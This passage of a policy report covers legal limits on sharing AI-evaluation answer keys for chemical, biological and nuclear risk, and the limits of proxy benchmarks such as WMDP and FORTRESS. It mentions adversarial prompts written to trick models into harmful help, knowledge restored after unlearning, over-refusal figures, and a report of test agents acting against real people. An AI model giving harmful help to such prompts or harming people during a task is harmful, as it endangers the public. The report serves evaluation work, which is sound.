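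Their evidence comes from models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. When the developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, left certain viral data out of training, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans restored some of the lost ability.

Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover data on what makes viruses dangerous to animals and to people, respectively. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. The controls get stricter with each level. For the most sensitive data, researchers would run their programs on a secure computer system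 and could take out only results that had passed a check.

The proposal is not law. It would apply to newly created data, so it would not affect an item based on published papers. It also would not affect most items about laboratory technique, such as the one about Problem P. The proposal's levels do not match the select-agent lists. The levels cover only viruses, so data about the plague bacterium would be at Level 0, while data about a virus on none of the lists could reach Level 4.

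This would most affect writers who use unpublished experiments as answer keys. Suppose an item asks whether Mutation M makes Virus V spread more easily, and the answer comes from a new experiment. That result could be Level 4 data, even if the reference answer is a single word. The writer might have to keep the key on the secure system, and the developer would then have to bring the model to that system, much as the NNSA's testers needed a copy of Claude. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which asks models to predict unpublished results, could need a similar arrangement if its experiments involved such data.

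The scheme could also fail to restrict the right data. It assumes that measurements of what a virus does are especially useful to a model, but Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues note that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revising.

One suggested safeguard is for data providers to plant decoys, realistic records with subtle biological impossibilities, to catch intruders. An item writer who unknowingly used a decoy would put a wrong answer in the answer key, and a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Providers would therefore have to tell approved evaluators which records were false.

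## The rules for evaluators in Britain and the European Union

British export control depends on where people are, while the American deemed-export rule depends on their nationality. An evaluator in London can therefore usually show Change C to a Chinese colleague in the same office without a licence, but may need one to open the same file on her own laptop in Paris. Britain also has a terrorism offence, with no close American equivalent, that can apply to someone merely for possessing an answer key.

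### Export control in Britain

The British government's guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology* defines controlled technology much as the EAR do. Anyone in Britain who sends it abroad needs a licence, even if it is encrypted, and this covers emailing it, showing it on a shared screen and reading it aloud over the phone. Whether opening a file in the cloud counts as an export depends on where the person opening it is, not where the servers are. An employee who opens her firm's answer key on a business trip abroad has therefore exported it to the country she is visiting, even if nobody else sees it.

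Transfers within Britain generally need no licence, whatever the recipient's nationality. *Export controls applying to academic research*, another government guide, confirms that Britain has no "deemed exports", although some foreign researchers need separate approval to study sensitive subjects. If the California office moved to London and used only British know-how, all five colleagues could grade the Toxin T item without an export licence.

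Article 18 of *The Export Control Order 2008* exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. A freely accessible website counts as the public domain, a point on which the ITAR is less clear. A site that requires a password does not count. British rules are stricter than the EAR about drafts. An author who sends controlled results to a foreign peer reviewer needs a licence even if she intends to publish them.

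The exemption for basic research is little help with most answer keys. It covers work that aims only to add to knowledge and does not address a specific technical problem, but Change C solves a technical problem.

Further rules apply when someone knows or suspects that information may be used for weapons of mass destruction, or when the government has told them so. According to *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help*, these rules cover information that is on no control list and even transfers within Britain, but not information in the public domain. The University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls* quotes the legal definition of such use, which includes "detection" and "identification" of these weapons as well as making them, so a defensive purpose does not automatically exempt a transfer.

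The British rule on technical assistance abroad restricts evaluators less than the American rule against services that "may assist" biological weapons. Article 19 of the 2008 Order applies only if the person is aware of an intended weapons use or the government has warned them of a possible one. It should not cover an evaluator who is testing a model, knows of no weapons project and has received no such warning.

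### Nuclear, terrorism and official-secrets offences

Three British statutes can apply to the information in a test item, even if it never leaves the country.

| British offence | Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term | Nearest American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act 1946, section 11 | Communicating information about atomic energy plant or its processes without consent | Knowledge of what the information describes | 5 years | Restricted Data offences |
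| Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, section 79 | Disclosing information that might prejudice the security of nuclear sites or material | Intent to prejudice security, or recklessness | 7 years | Rules on unclassified nuclear information (UCNI) |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Recording, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | No terrorist purpose needed | 15 years | Section 842(p), on teaching weapons-making |

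Section 79 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 protects information such as the guard schedule at a reactor, but not weapon designs in general. Section 80 lets ministers prohibit the disclosure of information about enriching uranium. Both sections carry a maximum sentence of seven years. A test item about Component B of Device W would not normally fall under either section.

The *Atomic Energy Act 1946* is closer to the American law on Restricted Data. It covers existing or proposed plant for producing or using atomic energy, and the processes inside it. It could well cover an unpublished answer about running a reprocessing plant. It applies less clearly to Device W, where coverage would depend on how widely a court read the word "plant".

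Section 11 of the 1946 Act is harsher than the American offences in one way, because the prosecution doesn't have to show that the accused intended harm or had reason to expect it. It is milder in other ways, because the government must consent to disclosure if the information is not important for defence, and repeating lawfully public information is not an offence. The section also has no equivalent of Part 1045's rule on compilations, so a British physicist who only collects published facts is in a better position than her American counterpart, although her own new deductions would not have that protection.

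The *Terrorism Act 2000* is the greater worry for people who write chemical and biological test items. Unlike section 842(p), its section 58 requires no criminal purpose. It can apply to someone who writes Change C down, keeps it on a laptop or reads it on a grading website.

The defence is a "reasonable excuse", which expressly includes academic research and journalism. Those are only examples, so an evaluator at a company or nonprofit can argue that safety testing also qualifies, but without the certainty that a university researcher has. A person also has an excuse if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained such information. That might protect an engineer who runs the software without reading the answers, but it would not help a grader whose job is to look for dangerous ones.

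Universities already handle this problem in other fields. The University of Edinburgh strongly advises staff and students to get ethics approval before they access terrorism-related material, and provides secure storage for it. An independent evaluator could do the same, keeping a dated approval for each project and a list of who may read the files. It could also run the project jointly with a university. There appears to be no public record of an AI evaluator being prosecuted under section 58.

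Official secrecy mainly binds people who get information through government work, much as section 2277 does in the United States. English PEN, a free-speech organisation, explains that government employees commit an offence if they disclose confidential information obtained from another state and the disclosure is likely to jeopardise British interests abroad. A British official who received a test item in confidence from CAISI could face prosecution for passing it to a private evaluator. A virologist who wrote the same item at home from her own knowledge would not break official-secrets law.

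### The AI Security Institute's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so it can work with secret information that no private evaluator could obtain. Its chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and software engineers. One job it advertised in 2026, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, requires two levels of security clearance, and the higher level typically needs about ten years' residence in Britain. British export law would let a newly arrived foreign virologist read an answer key in London, but the vetting rules would probably keep her off this team.

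Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute's scientists work closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess AI's "dual-use scientific capabilities". The institute also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, mainly for work on hacking and computer security.

UK AISI has private question sets for chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics including experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. UK AISI found that by 2025 the best models exceeded the biology baseline by about 60%, which works out to a score of roughly 61%.

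In longer tasks, a model writes a full laboratory protocol, and other models grade it out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. The institute also gives models software tools and asks them to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The model receives the database codes for the sequences it needs in the easy version, but has to work out which sequences to look for in the hard one. Models from 2025 could often find the sequences but struggled to put them together in the right order.

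The institute publishes trends across the more than 30 systems it has studied, but does not use them to compare particular models or developers. It also acknowledges that it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods. Readers can therefore learn that models have overtaken experts on these questions, but not whether a particular model on sale is dangerous. The NNSA has published far less about Claude's nuclear knowledge.

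Nuclear weapons are missing from this public work. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, named chemical and biological capabilities and hacking in its first plans for testing misuse. Its later trends report gives no nuclear results either. The government may test AI models for nuclear risks elsewhere in secret, but no public account appears to describe such tests.

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in a hacking test had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's fixes, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. The institute resumed most testing around the start of October.

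In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced a second British body with a similar name, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money. It will initially work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, not on testing models for hazardous knowledge.

### The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation

Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, applies directly in every EU country, although national authorities issue the licences. Its definition of an export includes sending controlled technology electronically to someone outside the EU, describing it to them over the phone, and giving them access to a shared folder that contains it. Most transfers between EU countries need no licence, so an evaluator in Paris could normally email Change C to Berlin without one. The exceptions are the most sensitive items, which are listed in a separate annex.

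Brockmann and Héau (2025) explain in *Use cases for emerging technologies to strengthen export controls on biological items* that "technology" can take the form of technical assistance as well as technical data. They add that even national authorities often find it particularly difficult to tell whether controls apply to technology.

The Regulation separately regulates technical assistance, which includes advice, training and passing on practical skills. If the authorities have told someone that the listed items involved may be for a weapons use, that person needs authorisation to help. Someone who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities. The rule also covers help given inside the EU to a temporary visitor who lives elsewhere. This is the Regulation's closest equivalent to the American deemed-export rule, but it depends on the visitor's residence and a suspected weapons use,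 not on nationality.

### Outside evaluators under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties and requires signatories to assess risks including CBRN weapons.

Signatories agree to bring in independent outside evaluators as well as testing their own models. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in model testing, good information security, and a willingness to protect the developer's confidential information. The developer must provide adequate access and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission. This restriction matters for hazardous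 items because it keeps a private test set from becoming the developer's training data.

The code doesn't override export law, however. If an American developer hires a Paris evaluator to meet its commitments, and the model gives the evaluator controlled know-how about Toxin T, someone still needs a BIS licence. The developer might then be tempted to use the exception for cases where no qualified evaluator can be found, by defining "qualified" to exclude anyone who needs a licence.

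The European Commission can also evaluate models itself and ask developers to restrict them. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission sought contractors to help with this work, including tests "private to the Commission", red-teaming and uplift studies. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the tender was worth €9.08 million and had six lots, one of which covers CBRN risks.

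A consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with Nemesys Insights among the subcontractors. Over three years they will model how attacks might happen, test leading models and brief the Commission on new developments. SecureBio will adapt its Virology Capabilities Test to the Commission's framework, write new biological tests where there are gaps, and measure how human experts perform on them (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI for similar work.

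American export rules also apply to this work. SecureBio is an American organisation, so it would need a BIS licence or an exception to send the Commission an unpublished answer about Toxin T. It could send Change C without one, because Belgium belongs to the Australia Group.

### One answer key, two evaluators

Suppose an evaluator in Boston and an evaluator in London want to share the item about Problem P and its answer key. Each has only ever been a citizen of the country where they work. Both countries control know-how about Organism X, since both follow the Australia Group's common lists.

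The question comes from a textbook, so either evaluator can send it to the other. The American can also send Change C to London without a BIS licence. But if the British evaluator corrects a typing mistake and emails the key back, she needs a British licence. The guidance applies to all controlled technology leaving Britain, even if it came from the United States.

| Material | Boston to London, under US law | London to Boston, under British law |
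|---|---|---|
| The question, and answers from textbooks | No licence | No licence |
| Change C, for an ordinary pathogen | No licence | Licence |
| Unpublished know-how about producing Toxin T | BIS licence | Licence |
| Technical data about Organism X modified for military use | DDTC authorisation | Licence |
| An average score with no technical detail | No licence | No licence |

The British government publishes open general licences that cover some transfers in advance, so a licence need not mean a long wait. The London evaluator should check whether one covers her transfer, though she cannot use one if the weapons end-use rules apply. If none covers it, she can apply for an individual licence, which usually lasts two years, or an open individual licence, which usually lasts five.

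The American could also fly to London, where she can show him her answers without an export licence because the transfer takes place within Britain. He can grade them at her desk, but he would need a licence to take a copy home on his laptop.

American law still applies to Change C after it reaches London. British law lets the evaluator show it to a Chinese colleague in her office, but the EAR treat that as a "deemed reexport" to China, which may need a BIS licence. Her team therefore has to record which parts of the key came from Boston. She should also get her project approval before the file arrives, because she will then possess a document that section 58 might cover.

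Neither the American nor the British evaluator should send the other the answer to the item about Device W. The American would risk committing an offence under the Atomic Energy Act. The British evaluator would need export advice and might need consent under the 1946 Act. The American definition of Restricted Data would also cover her answer, just as it would an American's.

If they cannot get the licences in time, they can exchange the harmless questions, grade their own models' answers and share only the scores. Neither could then check the other's grading, so a difference between their scores might come from the graders rather than the models.

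## Test items that outside evaluators can build, and what they measure

An outside evaluator who may not ask about a restricted subject can ask about something close to it, in a question called a proxy item. In the Organism X example, an evaluator who cannot use the unpublished Change C might ask how technicians solve Problem P in Organism Y, a harmless relative that textbooks cover. Anyone may write, read and publish that item. The difficulty is deciding what a model's answer about Organism Y implies about Organism X.

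### How WMDP chose its questions

The best-known set of proxy items is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety released it in 2024 with a consortium of more than 20 universities, consultants and companies. The final version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

| Domain | Items | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
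| Hacking | 1,987 | Finding weaknesses in software, exploiting them, staying inside a system |
| Biology | 1,273 | Virology, past weapons programmes, research on more dangerous pathogens, viruses used in gene therapy |
| Chemistry | 408 | General knowledge, synthesis, procurement, purification, deployment |
| Nuclear | 0 | None |

More than half of the test items are about hacking, and none cover nuclear weapons. Outsiders could not have confirmed the most important answers about nuclear weapons anyway.

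The writers began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack might happen, and asked what an attacker would need to know at each step. The biological model runs from choosing a threat through designing, building and testing it to releasing it, and focuses on diseases that could cause a pandemic. The chemical model runs from buying materials to using the weapon. Coverage is uneven. In chemistry, 127 of the 408 items test general knowledge and only 78 concern synthesis. In biology, the writers added nothing about releasing pandemic pathogens beyond the questions on historical attacks, because they thought the subject too sensitive.

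The Center for AI Safety did not want to publish the hazardous knowledge itself, so its writers looked for precursors, neighbours and components of it. A precursor is something a person must learn first, such as the ordinary version of Method M. A neighbour belongs to the same topic but carries less risk, such as Problem P in Organism Y. A component is one part of the whole, such as the purpose of Step 4 without the rest of the procedure.

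At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. If an expert flagged a question as sensitive, the team dropped it at once. Two more specialists judged the sensitivity of each biology and chemistry question, since those subjects raised most of the concerns. Outside lawyers then helped assess the whole set under the ITAR and the EAR. That review had to come before publication because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it.

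The reviewers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, about one for every ten they published. The Center kept these as a private set and used them to check the proxy. It tested a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on both sets before and after deliberately damaging the model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Its scores on the two sets were similar both times, which the Center took as evidence that WMDP is a reasonable proxy.

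This evidence is useful but limited. It comes from two versions of one weak model. With 122 questions, a score of around 60% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the test could miss a noticeable difference between the two sets. The same team also wrote both sets in the same format. The result suggests that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive multiple-choice questions, but nobody tested whether they can stand in for the work of making a weapon.

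### The proxy gap

The proxy gap is the difference between a model's score on proxy items and its success rate on the restricted task they stand for. In a hypothetical example, a government laboratory tests three models directly on a restricted Task T. Model A scores 30% on the proxy items and never completes Task T. Model B scores 85% and completes it in 10% of attempts. Model C scores 88% and completes it in 60% of attempts.

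An outside evaluator sees only the scores of 30%, 85% and 88%, and would reasonably treat Models B and C as equally worrying. Subtracting a fixed amount from each score wouldn't correct for the gap, because the gap is 75 points for Model B and 28 for Model C.

According to the Center, a model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. That possible limitation was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now, since models have become far better at that kind of reasoning.

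A low score is reassuring only if the task requires the tested knowledge. If nobody can complete Task T without solving Problem P, a model that cannot solve Problem P cannot give complete instructions for Task T. But if a supplier sells a kit that avoids Problem P, a model with a low score could still help someone complete the task by recommending the kit.

Suppose an evaluator initially estimates a 20% chance that a new model can do Task T, and treats a proxy score of 70% or more as high. The table shows the evaluator's revised estimate in three invented situations.

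| Situation | Capable models that score high | Other models that score high | Estimate after a low score | Estimate after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task T needs the tested knowledge | 95% | 40% | 2% | 37% |
| Task T can be done without it | 50% | 40% | 17% | 24% |
| Nearly every model scores high | 99% | 98% | 11% | 20% |

In the top row, the probability that a model is capable and scores low is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the probability that it is incapable and scores low is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A low score therefore reduces the estimated probability that the model is capable to 0.01 ÷ 0.49, or about 2%. A high score raises it only to 37%, because many models know the facts but can't do the task. In the middle row, neither result changes the estimate much.

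The bottom row describes saturation, when models have reached the top of the scale. At that point a high score does not change the estimate, and although a low score would still provide some information, fewer than two models in a hundred would get one.

### Low scores that mislead

A model can also score low on questions it could answer, most obviously by refusing. OpenAI's *deep research system card* describes a set of long written questions about biological threats. The version of the model without safeguards scored above 20% in every category, while the version with safeguards, which had much the same knowledge, refused and scored zero on all the practical stages. An outside evaluator who can test only the public version has to separate refusals from wrong answers, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does for WMDP. One of the four models in that report refused 0.6% of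 the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, too few to affect its scores much.

The Center built WMDP partly to test "unlearning", or altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The Center's own method scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text while preserving its response to ordinary text. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered its score on a broad test of general knowledge by only one point. But the method was imprecise, because the model's score on ordinary virology questions also fell to about the level of guessing.

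The knowledge could also be recovered. In a separate experiment, the Center applied the method to a related model and then trained it further on hacking text, which restored its score on the hacking questions. A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from a model that anyone can download and retrain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly warns that lower WMDP scores do not demonstrate that developers have removed a hazardous ability completely.

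### Scores near the ceiling

WMDP's biology questions were already easy for the best model of 2024, and later models have had little room to improve.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 64.7% | Center for AI Safety |
| OpenAI deep research, with web browsing | 90% | Not given | OpenAI |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | About 82% | 71% | Amazon |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
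| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |

The figures are not perfectly comparable because OpenAI used 1,520 biology questions, more than the final version of WMDP contains, and the testers may have posed the questions in different ways. The figures don't include the strongest models of December 2026, which presumably do at least as well.

Models can still score higher on the chemistry questions, but there are only 408 of them, so the scores are imprecise. The margin of error on Llama 4 Maverick's chemistry score is more than four points either way. The hacking questions looked harder in 2024, when GPT-4 scored 55.3% on them.

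A saturated set can still be used to compare models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Nova's scores are typical of frontier models. This may support the argument that releasing Nova adds little to what people can already get, but it doesn't show that Nova lacks hazardous knowledge. Amazon also used harder tests and studies with human participants.

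The true ceiling on scores is probably below 100%. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably been exposed to the key. Because WMDP is public, OpenAI treats it as contaminated, meaning that the model may have been exposed to the questions or discussions of them. Web browsing raised deep research's score by only three points, so looking up answers explained little of the score, but that comparison cannot detect questions the model memorised in training.

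Contamination can have a much larger effect than that. On public university-level hacking puzzles, the same model succeeded in 56.8% of attempts when it could browse the web. The figure fell to 39% when OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online.

### Questions about laboratory skill

Unlike WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test keeps its questions and, as far as possible, its answers off the public web.

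*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built its virology test set. Virologists described problems from their own laboratory work, often with a photograph, and asked what had gone wrong or what to do next. Much of the knowledge tested is tacit, meaning that people pick it up from colleagues rather than from papers. The 68 contributors had an average of almost six years' research experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who wrote it, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of more than 500 questions, 322 remained. By November 2026 the set had 279 questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and 172 of those need images.

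SecureBio left out a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous, and the test covers only standard methods that researchers use for good purposes. The items are therefore still proxies. They measure whether a model can fix a failing experiment, a skill an attacker would need as much as a vaccine researcher would.

In the first published results, experts averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached about 61%. The format partly explains the experts' low score. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which also used the test, describes questions with four to ten statements, where the model has to pick out all the true ones and gets no credit if it makes any mistake.

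If every question had five statements and test-takers judged each one independently, someone who was right about 74% of the statements would get 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Someone who was right about 91% of the statements would get roughly 61%. Experts and the best models would then be 17 points apart on single statements, instead of 39 on whole questions. Giving credit only when every statement is judged correctly makes guessing almost useless, but it also makes a moderate advantage look much larger.

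It also makes scores hard to compare across reports. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that o1 scored 59% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, well above what the more advanced o3 later scored on the Virology Capabilities Test. But OpenAI had asked o1 to choose a single answer to each question. Reflection tested Beam only on the questions without images.

Expert scores are also low because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, so an expert who does something different in her own laboratory loses the point. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus, and that models are surprisingly good at it. Identifying the consensus is a real ability, though not quite the same as knowing the correct answer.

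Private questions of this kind also raise export control concerns, because their answers are less likely to count as published. Items that are hard for a model to look up are therefore also harder for the evaluator to share with a foreign grader.

### Rubrics without an answer key

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. Its public set has 500 adversarial prompts, written to trick a model into giving harmful help. Of these, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, including 47 on nuclear and radiological ones. The rest cover terrorism, political violence and crime. The set uses only unclassified information.

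Each prompt has a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply. Three AI models answer each question, the majority answer counts, and the percentage of "yes" answers is the tested model's risk score for that prompt. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, to show whether a model is safe only because it refuses too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average risk score, 14 out of 100, but refused 22% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused under 1% of them and had a risk score of 78.

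Most outsiders who write about nuclear weapons are limited by their lack of a security clearance, and rubrics can get around this problem. For a prompt about Device W, an evaluator could use a rubric to check whether the reply names a part to change and whether it gives specific instructions for changing it. Neither check requires a clearance. The NNSA's review of Anthropic's synthetic prompts avoided the problem in a similar way.

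The drawback is that the score doesn't depend on whether a reply is correct. A reply that wrongly names Component C earns the same risk score as one that correctly names Component B, so a model that confidently invents an answer looks as dangerous as one that knows it. A highly knowledgeable model with good safeguards looks harmless, which may be true of the product but not of a stolen copy. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their writers, though experienced at attacking models, lack the specialised knowledge of real attackers. The AI judges agreed with human graders on 88% of the weapons prompts, which shows consistent grading but doesn't test whether the graders could recognise a useful answer.

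SecureBio's BioTIER tests the same ability for biology alone. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%. A developer can act on such a result within days, but it would not help anyone estimate what GPT-5.6 Sol knows.

### Nuclear questions from open sources

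OpenAI tested o1 on two sets of nuclear questions, which are the closest thing to a private nuclear knowledge test with published results. One set has 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on subjects relevant to the spread of nuclear weapons. The other has 87 harder questions that require expert or tacit knowledge, on topics such as sabotaging nuclear plants, buying radioactive material illicitly and evading detectors. OpenAI describes the harder material as unclassified but potentially sensitive.

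Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer who was then a fellow at MIT, wrote all 309 questions. o1 scored 70% on the harder set. With 87 questions, that score is consistent with a true rate of about 60% to 80%. The system card gives no human score for comparison.

OpenAI also had nine specialists try to get help from a version of o1 without safeguards. They rated 32 of their 42 conversations as low risk and ten as medium. Four had first been rated high, but other experts lowered those ratings after review. Such conversations can explore things that a fixed question can't cover. The "no comment" rule still applies if an expert recognises a real secret in the model's answer.

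OpenAI's early 2025 system card for deep research repeats the o1 card's caveat about classified information almost word for word. It adds that bomb material and the equipment to make it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to conceal, so OpenAI's reassurance depends partly on physical obstacles that question sets don't measure.

Public results of this kind have since become harder to find. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three tracked categories, including biological and chemical capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that nuclear and radiological risk became one of several "Research Categories". The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models for hacking, biology and chemistry, and the ability to improve AI, but not for nuclear risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists nuclear risk among those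 the company assesses, but readers can no longer follow the scores on Hecla's questions from one model to the next.

### The designs compared

The table sets out what each design draws on and who may write for it under American law.

| Test set and domain | Source material | Permitted authors | Release status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP: biology, chemistry, hacking | Mostly published knowledge near hazardous subjects | Anyone, if the answers are already public | Public | Biology is near the ceiling |
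| Virology Capabilities Test: virology | Experts' own laboratory experience | Anyone, but sharing a controlled answer with a foreign colleague may need a licence | Private | Measures general laboratory skill, not weapons work |
| FORTRESS: all weapons types, terrorism, crime | Unclassified subjects | Anyone, including people without clearances | About half public | Ignores whether an answer is correct |
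| OpenAI's nuclear sets: nuclear, radiological | Unclassified nuclear knowledge | People without clearances, at some risk of creating Restricted Data; people with access to it need a government review | Private | Leaves out classified steps |

Chemistry has the weakest coverage of the subjects that outsiders may lawfully test. The only chemical items in the table are WMDP's 408 questions and FORTRESS's 37 public prompts, and the FORTRESS prompts do not test knowledge. The law does not require this gap, since chemistry has no equivalent of Restricted Data.

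### Proxy scores and laboratory results

Researchers could test the proxy gap directly by giving each of several groups of novices a model with a different proxy score, then checking whether the groups with higher-scoring models did better in a laboratory. No published study appears to have done this.

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their strong results on biology benchmarks. They found that few novices completed the core laboratory tasks, and about as many did so without the models as with them. They describe this as a gap between benchmarks and real-world usefulness. One possible reason, based on the chat records, is that the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA.

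Benchmark scores could still be meaningful despite the trial's result. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, so the models' knowledge may have helped people get further, though not to the end. Every participant in that group could use all the models, so the trial cannot show whether a higher-scoring one would have helped more.

People can also fail to get the best answers a model can give. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, so the models' scores overstated the help those novices received. That part of the gap may shrink as people get better at using models, or as models need less prompting.

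Britain's AI Security Institute arranged laboratory checks for some written protocols, but little other evidence connects written answers to physical results. For most tests, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* is right that nobody has established whether accuracy on written tasks predicts laboratory success.

No public study appears to compare proxy scores with a government's classified results. The NNSA could make this comparison for nuclear weapons by running Hecla's questions and its own on the same models. If both sets ranked the models in the same order, outsiders would have some reason to trust the unclassified questions. The agency might be able to publish that finding alone without revealing any answers.

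### Are proxy items enough?

The case for relying on proxy items is stronger than these problems suggest, because the items are legal, cheap and quick to rerun on every new model. A developer mainly needs to know when a model might have become dangerous, so that it can start more expensive testing, and a rising proxy score can signal this without anyone handling a real secret. The 122 sensitive questions are also some evidence that public items track more hazardous ones.

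Critics often object that knowledge isn't the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs equipment and materials. The Center answers that laboratory work is getting easier to automate and outsource, and that some knowledge helps people get around those obstacles. Both points are reasonable grounds for testing knowledge, but a knowledge score still doesn't measure the whole danger.

Missing subjects are a more serious objection. Writers and lawyers remove items for being hazardous, so the gaps aren't random and the set may misrepresent what a model knows. A model could improve greatly at exactly the subjects they removed while its proxy score stayed the same. For nuclear weapons, there is also no private set like the Center's 122 questions to check the score against.

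Answer keys that nobody can confirm used to be mainly a nuclear problem, but they are becoming a problem in biology too. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key, and it asked how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. In biology, a laboratory can settle the dispute by doing the experiment, at least for harmless organisms, but an outsider can't run an experiment to settle a question about Device W.

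The number of writers matters because people who think alike leave out the same things. A score on Hecla's questions partly measures agreement with Hecla, however good he is. The biological sets have many more writers, but the organisations behind them overlap. SecureBio staff helped to write WMDP and built the Virology Capabilities Test, while Scale AI helped with WMDP and built FORTRESS. Good results on all three therefore amount to fewer than three independent confirmations. Including specialists from other countries would help, where export control allows it.

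Keeping test items secret makes results harder to reproduce. Anyone can rerun WMDP, but its scores may reflect memorised answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its nuclear result or discover that a question was badly worded. FORTRESS is a sensible compromise. Knight and colleagues wrote 1,010 prompts and published 500 of them, which others can run with the instructions on Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS* page. Evaluators can use the private half to detect leaks, as SecureBio does with its holdout items. SecureBio also runs one private test on many developers' models, which is another reasonable approach, although readers then have to trust SecureBio.

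The defence therefore holds for weak models and for noticing trends. If a small model scores near chance on WMDP, and has neither refused questions nor undergone unlearning, it probably cannot guide anyone through a task that needs that knowledge. The defence fails for the leading models of 2026, which score too high on public biology questions for the results to rule anything out. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they score well above the experts who wrote the answer key. An evaluator who wants to argue that such a model is safe needs other evidence, from harder private items, from people working in laboratories or from the strength of the safeguards.
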